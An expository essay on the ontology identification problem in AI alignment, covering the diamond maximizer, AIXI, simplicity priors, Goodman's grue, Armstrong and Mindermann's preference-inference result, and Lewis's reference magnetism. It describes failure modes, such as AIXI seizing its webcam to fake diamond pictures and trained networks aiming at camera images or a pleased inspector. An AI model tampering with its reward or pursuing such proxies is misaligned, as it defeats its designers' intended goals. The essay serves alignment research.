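# The ontology identification problem: how an AI system's goal terms refer to the intended things, and whether naturalness or simplicity priors can secure it

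## What the ontology identification problem is

The ontology identification problem is how to make an AI system's goal refer to the things its designers have in mind, when the system describes the world in its own terms and may later change those terms. A designer who wants a machine to make diamonds or keep patients healthy has to connect "diamond" or "healthy" to something in the machine's internal model of the world, and may not know how that model is organised. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, study this problem separately from the question of which goals are good, because it arises even for uncontroversial goals.

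A system's *world model* is its internal account of how its surroundings work and how they produce its sense data. The *ontology* of a world model is the set of objects, properties and variables it uses to describe the world. A chemist's ontology includes atoms and bonds, and a chess program's includes pieces and squares. A *goal term* is the part of a goal that should stand for something in the world, such as "diamond" in "make diamonds". *Reference* is the relation between such a term, or an internal representation, and the thing or category it stands for. The *intended category* is the one the designers mean. A *prior* is the set of weights that rival hypotheses have before the evidence is considered.

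A *utility function* assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent with a utility function chooses the action with the highest expected number. The outcomes are usually states of the world as the agent's ontology describes it. A programmer can assign the numbers by hand only if they understand the ontology. De Blanc (2011) pointed out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that programmers will typically understand an ontology they designed, but may not understand one the agent learned from experience.

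### The diamond maximizer

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, set out the standard thought experiment. The task is to write a program that would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. Yudkowsky presented this as an open problem even when the program is allowed more computing power than the universe could supply.

Yudkowsky defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The utility of a history of the universe is the total spacetime interval (roughly, the time a clock moving with each atom would measure) that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. He left finer points to the reader, such as what "bound" means in a quantum system. Any precise definition will do as long as maximizing it does not produce something people would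 refuse to call diamond.

Yudkowsky chose a goal as dull as making diamond because, if a machine meant to make people happy went wrong, the cause might just be a bad account of happiness. If making diamond is still hard, the difficulty of alignment cannot come only from the complexity of human values. An even simpler version, the "unreflective" diamond maximizer, runs on a computer outside the world it acts on and exchanges only inputs and outputs with that world. It meets no other agents whose choices depend on predicting what it will choose. This removes puzzles about self-modelling and strategic reasoning, and Yudkowsky thought it plausible that ontology identification was the main remaining difficulty. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the page that he doubted the diamond case was much easier than the real one.

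The crispness depends on an ontology. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and still counts as carbon because the definition allows "any number of neutrons", but a chemist of 1900 could not have written that clause. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the website where Yudkowsky published much of this work, distinguishes two obstacles. The first is an unknown substrate. Protons consist of quarks, quarks may consist of something else, and nobody can be sure that list is final. The second is an unknown representation. A designer might know exactly what diamonds are and still not know where they appear in the agent's world model.

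### AIXI and its unlabelled programs

The unknown representation is easiest to see in AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In a separate page on AIXI, Yudkowsky (2015) compared it to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but has to be understood before anything more complicated. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but the argument below applies equally to AIXI-tl, a bounded variant that considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that finish within time *t*.

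AIXI works in cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, say a movement of a limb, and receives an observation $o_k$, say a camera image, together with a number $r_k$, the reward. Its hypotheses about the environment are computer programs. Each program $q$ takes AIXI's actions as input and prints the observations and rewards that would follow. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the rule for choosing an action in one line:

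$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The AIXI equation is easiest to read from the right. For each complete history of actions, observations and rewards up to the last cycle, $m$, the rightmost sum adds up the weights of all programs that print exactly that history's observations and rewards when run on $U$. $U$ is a universal machine, which can execute any program. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so ten extra bits divide its weight by 1,024. The total measures how plausible the history is, and it multiplies the rewards still to come, $r_k+\cdots+r_m$. The alternating sums and maxima then average over what the environment might send and pick the best action at each later step. AIXI learns by eliminating programs whose output disagrees with the past.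 *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the resulting weighted mixture of environments as AIXI's "world model".

Suppose a designer wants AIXI to maximise diamond. A program affects AIXI's calculation only through its length and printed output. The bracketed rewards are outside the sum over programs and depend only on the printed output. A diamond count would have to go inside that sum, as a function $D(q, a_1..a_m)$ that gives the amount of diamond in the world that program $q$ describes. The function would have to work for every program that might fit the evidence, and nobody knows how to write it.

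The obstacle is that the designers specified the format of a program's output but not how the program computes it. They can interpret the output because it has to match the bits from the webcam. If the webcam points at a tray of stones, one program might predict the picture by tracking atoms, and another by tracking coloured surfaces and light, with no atoms anywhere. Two programs of equal length that print the same bits have equal weight, however they produce them. Even where the leading program does contain an atom-by-atom model of the room, no general rule connects a pattern on its working tape to a carbon atom. The simplicity prior doesn't provide such a rule, since it ranks whole programs by length and doesn't identify which part of a program, if any, stands for diamond.

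In an extreme case from Arbital, a program might predict well because it simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and starts predicting AIXI's input. To extract a diamond count, $D$ would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thinking, and locate a concept resembling "diamond". Even then, it would succeed only if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond there was in the outer universe. $D$ has to handle even this far-fetched case because it has to cover all programs. Hutter comments on the subject only briefly: "Any *ontology* is implicit in these programs."

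So AIXI can pursue only functions of its own record of actions and inputs. Rewarding it for pictures of diamonds does not get around this, because it could then build a device that takes over the webcam and shows it pictures. A more general theory of its goals does not get around it either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with any continuous utility function, partly because alignment may call for utility functions that a user can specify. These functions still assign numbers to histories of actions and inputs, not to states inside the programs.

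As de Blanc noted, a goal about inputs has the advantage that it never loses its meaning, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same however much the agent revises its model of physics. He still found this approach unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is a proxy for those changes that the agent may try to manipulate.

### Three questions under one name

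Writing on ontology identification often fails to distinguish whether a system has the intended concept, whether its goal is attached to that concept, and whether the goal stays attached when the system's world model changes. A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting all of them.

Here, a system has the concept of diamond if some part of its world model tracks diamond. A model that predicts camera images from surfaces and light may have no such part. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposed computing an agent's utility from its learned model of the environment, using specifications that the agent would match to parts of that model, but acknowledged that the specifications "may fail to match anything in the learned model". It is hard to tell from a failed match whether the concept is missing or is present in a form that the specification does not fit.

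A system can have an accurate concept of diamonds without having diamonds as its goal. An AIXI whose best program simulated every atom in the room would have excellent information about diamonds but would still maximise reward. Better prediction would improve that information without changing the goal. Showing that a system represents diamonds therefore doesn't show that it aims at them.

An attachment that holds now may also fail later. de Blanc described an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its ontology defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum ontology that doesn't refer to atoms, its utility function no longer determines how good any state is. *Rebinding* means attaching the old goal to the new world model so that it still concerns the same things. New physics is a vivid example, but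 probably not the usual one. According to Arbital, a practical agent can be expected to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it learns anything new about what they are made of, and either change can break the attachment.

Published definitions of the problem differ in scope. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, defines it as connecting ontologies to a system's goals so that a change of ontology does not alter the goal's effect. The thesis argues that even this definition covers many problems, which vary in difficulty and need different methods. Arbital's version also includes finding diamonds in the agent's model to begin with. It therefore helps to check which part of the problem a claimed solution addresses, since a reliable rule for rebinding a goal after a change of ontology would be of little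 use if the designer had attached the goal to the wrong thing.

### Goals that come from training

Current AI systems do not run on a hand-written utility function. Wyeth and Hutter note that frontier systems are trained mainly by next-token prediction, in which a network learns to predict the next piece of a text, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) still plays an important role. The problem might seem to disappear when there is no formula in which "diamond" has to be defined.

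The problem changes form when the system is a trained neural network. Training adjusts the network's parameters to improve a score, which usually depends on the network's output, for example on the probability it gave to the next word or the rating its action earned. As with AIXI's programs, the internals count only through their effect on the output. Suppose a factory robot earns reward whenever an inspection camera shows a diamond. A network that aims at diamonds, one that aims at diamond-like camera images and one that aims at a satisfied inspector will all score the same as long as the camera works and nobody tampers with it, so the training record fits all three. In one respect the designers are worse off than the author of a utility function, who knows which term needs a referent. They have to find both the goal and the concept inside the network, and further training can change the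 representations on which the goal depends.

The comparison with AIXI is limited because AIXI's hypotheses include every possible program, whereas a trained network has a particular architecture and training history. The network's internal categories may be far more regular than the AIXI argument implies, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

A commenter on Arbital's page raised a related objection, that the difficulty is an artefact of the toy example. The commenter argued that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to specify a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, which everyone already agrees won't work for real goals. On this view, whatever mechanism lets a system learn from its perceptions what a "programmer" is should let it learn the same thing again under new physics. Six months later the commenter still considered this a serious concern and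 reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently had the same response. The objection is a good one against attaching utility functions by hand, but it is weaker against the wider problem, because the learning mechanism still has to pick out diamonds rather than pictures of them. The commenter also granted that there did seem to be "some real problem" about getting agents to care about things in the real world.

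### History

In a 2011 paper from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), de Blanc named the breakdown an "ontological crisis" and offered an admittedly ad hoc procedure for translating a utility function from an old ontology to a new one. Yudkowsky, of the same institute, published a page on the diamond maximizer on the website Arbital in April 2015 and one on AIXI that August. Arbital ended in 2017, and its public pages are now on the discussion forum LessWrong (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*). In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano had founded, published a report that addressed the problem in terms of knowledge instead of goals. It considered how to train a *reporter*, a component that answers human questions from another model's internal state.

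## Simplicity priors and the categories they favour

### Why examples leave the category open

Suppose designers try to teach a machine the goal term "diamond" by example. They show it 20 stones, label 8 of them "diamond" or "not diamond", and leave it to classify the rest. If a category is any assignment of yes or no to each of the 20 stones, the labels fix 8 answers and leave the other 12 open, so $2^{12}$, or 4,096, categories fit the labels. With $N$ possible cases and $n$ labels, the number is $2^{N-n}$.

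Each unlabelled stone is in exactly half of those 4,096 categories. A machine that gave every category equal weight would therefore assign each of these stones a 50% chance of belonging to the intended one. A ninth label would halve the number of remaining categories but would not change the odds for the other 11 stones.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that a machine with no initial preference among categories can't learn from earlier tasks which ones to expect. A series of learning tasks is itself a list of cases, with a whole category in place of each label, so the same counting argument applies to whole categories. In their toy model of evolution, if a population begins as an even sample of all possible behaviours, the creatures that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on the fourth.

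Most of the 4,096 categories are arbitrary lists that nobody would propose, but a wrong category can also be compact and fit all the evidence. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described one in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). For some future time $t$, an object is "grue" if it is observed before $t$ and is green, or is not observed before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Emeralds first observed after $t$ should be green if all emeralds are green, but blue if all emeralds are grue, though no emerald has to change colour in either case.

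Grue is the classic *gerrymandered category*, one that fits the examples but groups other cases arbitrarily. A version for the diamond maximizer would be "diamond if made before 2030, cubic zirconia (a common imitation) if made later". Every label that designers supply in 2026 fits this category as well as it fits "diamond". A machine that learned this category would make diamonds until 2030, then switch to cubic zirconia.

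### Weighing categories by length

The natural complaint about the 2030 category is that it takes longer to describe. A *simplicity prior* turns that complaint into a number. Choose a programming language or, equivalently, a universal machine $U$ that runs programs written in it. The Kolmogorov complexity $K_U(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$. For a category, $x$ can be a rule that decides membership. The prior then gives category $c$ the weight

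$$w(c)=2^{-K_U(c)}$$

so, as with AIXI's programs, each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to no more than 1, provided that no valid program is the opening part of another.

Ray Solomonoff, who proposed this kind of prior in 1964, applied it to predicting sequences. His prior counts every program whose output begins with the sequence $x$, and not only the shortest:

$$M_U(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

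where $|p|$ is the length of program $p$. AIXI's weighting of its programs is this prior with the agent's actions added as an input.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rule for "diamond" takes 40 bits and the rule for "diamond until 2030, then zirconia" takes 65. The prior odds in favour of "diamond" are then $2^{-40}/2^{-65}=2^{25}$, or about 33 million to one. By Bayes's rule, new evidence multiplies these odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses assign to it. Both assign the same probability to every label before 2030, so the ratio is always 1, and after a million labelled stones the odds are still 33 million to one. Until someone labels a stone made after the switch, only the prior favours "diamond" over the gerrymandered category.

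The figure of 33 million applies to one rival, and there are many others with different dates and substitutes. Suppose that 10 of the 25 extra bits encode the "until... then..." construction and 15 specify the date and the substitute. There are then $2^{15}$ such rivals with a combined weight of $2^{-50}$, and the odds against the whole group are only 1,024 to one.

This method has a guarantee, which *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) sets out as the standard result for a learner that mixes many hypotheses. The learner's loss on each case is $\log_2(1/q)$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the correct answer. Its total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most $\log_2(1/w)$, where $w$ is the hypothesis's starting weight. A 40-bit category that always labels correctly has zero loss, so the learner's total loss is at most 40 bits. Each wrong guess adds at least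 one bit of loss, because the learner gave the correct answer a probability of one half or less. So a learner that receives the correct label after each guess will make at most 40 wrong guesses, whatever order the cases come in.

That is a strong result about prediction, but it offers less protection to a goal term. It limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen or how serious they are, and it assumes that someone keeps supplying the correct labels, which a machine working unsupervised after training does not receive. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the learner's long-run reliability. The learner is reliable because every hypothesis has some positive weight, and a prior that gave 40 bits to the zirconia rule and 65 to "diamond" would satisfy the same theorem.

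### The choice of language

The complexity $K_U$ depends on the machine $U$. The *invariance theorem* limits how much. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every }x.$$

This is because either machine can run the other's programs using an interpreter of fixed length. Putting the interpreter in front turns any program for $V$ into a program for $U$.

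The constant hardly matters for a very long string, but it can matter for a category, whose description may be short. In the example above, a constant of 13 bits, less than two characters of ordinary text, would allow "diamond" to rise from 40 bits to 53 and its rival to fall from 65 to 52, which reverses the preference. Sterkenburg points out that for any given sequence, one can choose two machines that make its complexities differ by any amount.

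Goodman's example shows such a reversal in words. It pairs "grue" with "bleen", which applies to objects that are blue if observed before $t$ and green otherwise. An English speaker defines "grue" and "bleen" in terms of "green" and "blue", but the course notes *Goodman’s new riddle of induction* define "green" and "blue" in terms of "grue" and "bleen".

| Word | In a language with "green" and "blue" | In a language with "grue" and "bleen" |
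|---|---|---|
| green | green | grue if observed before $t$, otherwise bleen |
| grue | green if observed before $t$, otherwise blue | grue |

In a language that takes "grue" and "bleen" as basic, "green" needs a longer definition that mentions a date, so a simplicity prior over that language favours "grue". The prior can't exclude "grue" on the grounds that its definition mentions a time, because whether a word's definition does so depends on which words the language takes as basic. The philosopher David Lewis proposed privileging the language whose basic words stand for natural properties, which adds a substantive assumption to simplicity.

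Ebtekar and colleagues state the difficulty in its most general form. Any prior is a simplicity prior in some description language, namely one that gives an item of weight $w$ a description of $\log_2(1/w)$ bits, rounded up. A preference for simple categories therefore rules nothing out until someone fixes the description language.

### How a bad reference machine ruins AIXI

For pure prediction, a poor choice of language generally only slows learning, since a change of machine adds at most a constant to the bound on errors. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no comparable theorem can hold for AIXI. An agent's actions determine which evidence it will see, so a bad prior can keep it away from the evidence that would correct that prior.

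Their "dogmatic prior" works as follows. Pick any computable policy (a rule for choosing actions), such as doing nothing. Let $\xi$ be AIXI's usual mixture of environments. Now invent an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows the policy, and pays no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Mix the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

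with $\varepsilon$ a small positive number. This is a legitimate universal mixture because every computable environment still has some weight. While AIXI does nothing, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so no observation shifts weight from one to the other. This is the same trouble as with the labels before 2030. If AIXI departs from the policy, only $\xi$ can pay anything, and the expected value (on a scale from 0 to 1) is below $\varepsilon$. AIXI therefore does nothing for as long as doing nothing promises more than $\varepsilon$.

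The policy can be poor. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, Leike and Hutter describe a policy that gets every third bit right, for an average reward of one third. Under the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI follows this policy, although guessing by coin toss would average one half. They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps. Its reference machine scrambles the agent's actions with the first $m$ bits of each program. Averaged over all programs, the agent's expected reward then doesn't depend on its actions, so every policy counts as optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", under which the bounded variant AIXI-tl never acts.

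Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but a general test that would rule them out is hard to find. The obvious test requires that the suspect machine and an ordinary one can each run the other's programs with a short interpreter. The dogmatic machine can pass this test if its policy is simple. It needs an interpreter of only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, which is 10 bits when $\varepsilon$ is one thousandth, and the ordinary machine needs a fairly short interpreter to run the dogmatic machine's programs. The test also needs an ordinary machine to compare against, so we still have to choose which machine counts as ordinary.

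Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid choosing a reference machine by weighting each machine by how short a program other machines need to simulate it, but the stable set of weights he was looking for doesn't exist. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over the machines and averages their predictions. It finds that this gives the same class of priors as before, as long as the average includes all universal machines. This approach replaces the choice of a machine with a choice of weights on machines.

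Exploration is a partial remedy. Leike and Hutter cite an agent that adds deliberate exploration to AIXI's rule and approaches optimal reward on average, whichever reference machine is used. However, this agent has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another way to lessen the problem, Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random according to its weight. Exploration corrects beliefs about what actions lead to, but an agent would not learn from it whether its designers count zirconia made in 2031 as diamond, unless it asked them.

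### Ways of fixing the language

*Realism about the external world* (2026) takes seriously only predictions that hold for every choice of universal machine. For example, after a long enough run of 1s, every Solomonoff prior gives a probability close to 1 that the next symbol is also a 1. But this kind of agreement concerns the long run, and a goal term has to be learned from a limited set of labels. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result that universal priors can distribute their weight arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed length. So for any given training set, some universal machine will favour a category that goes wrong on the next case.

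Another idea is to define categories in the vocabulary of physics. Known physical laws contain no reference to the year 2030, so a category that switches on that date needs a longer definition, while "carbon atoms with four bonds to other carbon atoms" is fairly short. This is a sensible choice of language for diamonds. But a speaker of the grue language could still rewrite the laws of optics in grue terms, with dates where the usual version has none, so preferring the usual version is a further commitment, though one that almost everybody shares. Using physics also helps much less with "healthy patient", which has no short definition in terms of particles, and it ties the goal to a physical theory that may later change.

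Ebtekar and colleagues offer the most developed answer. They replace absolute simplicity with *accessibility*, which is how briefly one can point to something given the information one already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but three words are enough for a reader who knows where to find a copy. Formally, they give the universal machine access to an extra tape $q$ that contains all the background information, such as a snapshot of the web, and they write $M^q$ for the Solomonoff prior on this enlarged machine. Their main theorem compares its loss $L$ on data $x$ with that of any other predictor, $\mu_p$, whose code is $p$:

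$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\;MI^q(p:x)+\text{constant}.$$

The term $MI^q(p:x)$ measures how much information about the data is in $p$ but not in $q$. A rival can do substantially better only if its code already contains some of this information.

Their running example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. An unknown function maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. Most people guess $f(x)=x$, which maps 0 to 0, but $x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fits equally well and maps 0 to 9. A program that settles on $f(x)=x$ after a single example is easy to write, but one that settled on the second function that early would need the other examples built into it.

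This makes the choice of language less arbitrary. Human dictionaries and textbooks are full of "diamond" and "green", so a machine with access to them can specify those categories briefly. It can also specify "grue" fairly briefly, because the same libraries contain Goodman's work. However, the theorem is about predicting data. Where two categories imply the same data, it doesn't determine which of them the goal term refers to, and it gives no reason to reject a hypothesis that predicts perfectly by positing something like a distant simulator.

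Sterkenburg is sceptical of the search for a privileged machine. He writes that arguments for one "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning built-in assumptions that suit some situations and not others. He also observes that any real learning method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior on some machine. He advises studying the assumptions a method actually makes, which for neural networks includes asking what sort of simplicity they favour. Ebtekar and colleagues are much more hopeful about universal induction, but they agree with Sterkenburg that the preference has to come from outside the data. The designers are therefore responsible for the preference used to interpret a goal term, whether they choose it openly or inherit it from an architecture.

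### When the intended answer is not among the simplest

In the diamond example, the intended category had the shorter description. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines a goal term for which this is probably not true. Suppose a machine's goal is to give a person what they want, which it must learn from the person's behaviour. The paper assumes that the machine already knows the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The machine can therefore predict the person perfectly, and only has to work out what they want.

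A person's behaviour depends on what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent the wants by a reward function $R$ and the pursuit by a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases and errors. Together they must reproduce the person's actual policy $\pi$, so $p(R)=\pi$. But a planner that ignores its input and always outputs $\pi$ satisfies this equation for every reward function, so behaviour places no limit on $R$. Whatever an AI system does, its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible under some compatible reward function.

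In a poker example from their appendix, Alice holds a full house, Bob is betting confidently, and Alice decides to call. She might be calling because she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might be fond of Bob, want him to win, and think from his manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites but lead to the same action.

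A simplicity prior would normally be the way to choose among planner-reward pairs that fit the behaviour, and here it applies to each pair as a whole. Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy $\pi$, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Several absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because a short program can build them from $\pi$. Another absurd pair negates both the correct planner and the correct reward, which leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few bits of complexity.

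| Pair | What it implies about the person | An assumption that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| A planner that always outputs $\pi$, with zero reward | The person follows a fixed rule and wants nothing | People care about some outcomes |
| A planner that maximises immediate reward, with a reward for doing whatever $\pi$ does | The person wants each action they take and never errs | People make mistakes |
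| A planner that minimises immediate reward, with a penalty for doing whatever $\pi$ does | The person always takes the action they like least | People tend to get what they want more often than chance |
| The correct planner and reward with both signs reversed | The person wants the opposite of what they really want, and pursues it backwards | People tend to get what they want more often than chance |

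The last step is that the correct pair is more complex than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conjecture but do not prove it. A reasonable account of a person has to include how strong each bias is, for instance why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures and sometimes within one person from day to day. Predicting the behaviour requires none of this information, so including it makes the description longer than the absurd ones.

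To use invented numbers, suppose $\pi$ takes 10,000 bits to describe, each absurd pair adds 30, and the correct pair adds 500. The prior then favours each absurd pair over the correct one by $2^{470}$ to one. If reversing both signs takes 10 bits, the odds between the correct pair and its opposite are at most 1,024 to one in either direction. A machine that adopted the opposite pair would act to give the person as little as possible of what they want.

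The result also depends on the language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. It fails in a language that encodes the correct pair as the single symbol "0", so they require a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or running a planner take few bits. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't fix the prior, although for two of the absurd pairs their argument works only if the planner can read the reward function's source code.

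### How far the replies go

More data about the person can't help, since the machine already has data on what they would do in every situation. Data help more once the planner is fixed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers the case where the person is known to choose near-optimally in a specified way. Behaviour in one environment then determines the reward function up to "shaping" (roughly, bonuses for entering a state that the person repays on leaving it). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that observations from sufficiently different environments yield a reward function that carries over to new ones, even if some ambiguity remains. These results are useful, but they assume a known planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour cannot reveal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends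 the question to an agent's beliefs and finds that behaviour only partly identifies the agent's world model, so an observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do when the environment changes.

A language fitted to physics does no better here. It might make some absurd pairs longer, but a minus sign adds little length in any vocabulary that physicists would recognise, so the reversed pair remains close in length to the correct one.

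One could object that the argument proves too much, since it seems to apply to physics as well. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and a starting state, and an absurd split that calls the entire shortest program "law" is no longer than the usual one. This seldom troubles physicists because both splits give the same predictions, but the choice matters for a machine that acts on the reward half of a split.

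Armstrong and Mindermann themselves propose adding normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They infer that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The assumptions in the table's last column would rule out the four pairs listed there, but not others, such as a pair whose planner follows a fixed rule in half of all situations and maximises immediate reward in the rest. Assuming that people are rational apart from random noise gives an answer, but often the wrong one, because human errors are systematic. Nobody has shown how small a set of assumptions would be enough. This is still the strongest reply, because it supplies information that neither the behaviour nor the simplicity prior contains.

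One could also look at how the person reaches a decision. In the poker example, Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, and the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is low. Anyone who read the code could tell which Alice wanted money, but only if variables with names like "P_win" stood for what the names suggest, and the variables in a human brain don't have names.

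## Naturalness as a condition on what a word refers to

A word, like a variable called "P_win", needs something besides its spelling to connect it to a thing. Philosophers of language disagree about what makes "diamond" refer to diamonds. One answer is that the right interpretation of a language is the one that makes most of its speakers' beliefs true. Around 1980 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this answer leaves what words refer to almost completely undetermined.

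### Swapping the referents

Imagine a world that contains only a diamond, a strawberry and a pebble. Its language has three names and three predicates. An interpreter can swap the diamond and the strawberry throughout:

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Gem" | the diamond | the strawberry |
| "Berry" | the strawberry | the diamond |
| "Rock" | the pebble | the pebble |
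| "is a diamond" | true of the diamond | true of the strawberry |
| "is red" | true of the strawberry | true of the diamond |
| "scratches" | true of the diamond and the pebble, in that order | true of the strawberry and the pebble, in that order |

Every sentence has the same truth value on both interpretations. "Gem is a diamond" is true on both because the name's referent and the predicate's extension change in the same way, and "Berry scratches Rock" is false on both.

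Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, gives the general proof. Let $\varphi$ be any rearrangement of the objects. If a name ordinarily refers to $a$, let it refer to $\varphi(a)$. If a predicate ordinarily stands for a function $f$ from objects to truth values, let it stand for $f\circ\varphi^{-1}$, which undoes the rearrangement before applying $f$. The simplest sentences then keep their truth values, since

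$$f(\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(a)))=f(a),$$

and longer sentences keep theirs because they depend on the simple ones.

If we know only which sentences people accept in which circumstances, we can't tell which interpretation is right. The interpreter can make a matching swap in every possible circumstance, and each sentence will still be true in exactly the same circumstances. This makes the swap fairly harmless to a goal. A machine that tries to make "there are many diamonds" true would still have to make diamonds, whatever "diamond" refers to after the swap.

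Putnam's wider and more threatening argument targets a view that Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, called global descriptivism. A detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders, and this works because the detective's other words already refer to things. Global descriptivism applies this method to all words at once, so that the right interpretation is whichever one makes the speakers' total theory true. But almost any world with enough objects can make almost any consistent theory true, on some interpretation. "The vault is full of diamonds" could be true of a vault full of gravel, given suitable referents for "vault", "full" and "diamonds".

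The obvious remedy is to add a constraint, for example that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it. Putnam replied that this is "just more theory", because it adds a sentence containing the word "causes", which needs interpreting like any other word. Lewis answered that Putnam had misunderstood what a constraint is. The interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, not just make a sentence about it true.

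### Lewis's eligible referents

Lewis looked for the missing constraint in the things people refer to. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (Lewis, 1983), a property is any class of actual or possible things, however miscellaneous. Any two objects share infinitely many properties in this sense, so sharing one usually doesn't show that they are alike. A small minority of properties are *natural*. These properties make the things that share them resemble one another, and they affect what things can cause.

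Lewis proposed that the right interpretation of speakers' words best balances making their theory true with giving the words natural referents. Philosophers now call this reference magnetism. Suppose an interpreter reinterprets the speakers' words by swapping one diamond with one strawberry throughout. "Is a diamond" then applies to every diamond but one, plus a strawberry. This interpretation fits the speakers' theory as well as the ordinary one does, but its referents are less natural.

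Naturalness comes in degrees, and a word can still refer to an unnatural property, as "grue" does. Lewis uses Saul Kripke's example of "quaddition", which agrees with addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 when a number exceeds some bound. Quadding is "worse by a disjunction", so a person means addition by default unless they say or think something that makes addition a bad fit. Similarly, if a machine's labels all date from before 2030, its term would refer by default to diamond rather than to "diamond until 2030, then zirconia", unless something in its workings favoured the switch.

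### Length of definition from physics

For Lewis, the perfectly natural properties are those that fundamental physics discovers, such as mass, charge, and the colour and flavour of quarks. Other properties are less natural the longer the "chains of definability" that connect them to these. Williams measures the length of a chain by counting the connectives in the shortest definition that uses only words for perfectly natural properties. The permitted connectives must also be fixed, because otherwise an invented one could make any definition very short. This measure closely resembles a simplicity prior whose description language comes from physics. Lewis never worked out the details, and said in a letter that he had no theory of the simplicity of definitions.

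The chain of definitions for "diamond" is fairly short. Two up quarks and one down quark make a proton, a nucleus with six protons is carbon, and Yudkowsky's definition adds the four bonds. However, "carbon" has a shorter definition than "diamond" and is therefore more natural. Only fit with use keeps "diamond" from referring to carbon, since people refuse to call pencil lead diamond. Lewis left it vague how to weigh fit against naturalness. If naturalness counted for too much, "diamond" in a machine's goal would refer to carbon, and the machine could meet the goal by making soot.

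"Strawberry" is much harder to define in terms of quarks, and nobody has done it. A definition would have to go through molecules, cells and plants, and probably the ancestry of a particular group of plants. A rival category such as "small, red and roughly conical" may well have a shorter definition, and so count as more natural, because shape and reflected light are closer to physics than ancestry is. But the rival includes plastic strawberries, and people withdraw the word when they find that a fruit is plastic. Fit with usage therefore favours the intended category again, though here it would have to outweigh the rival's greater naturalness.

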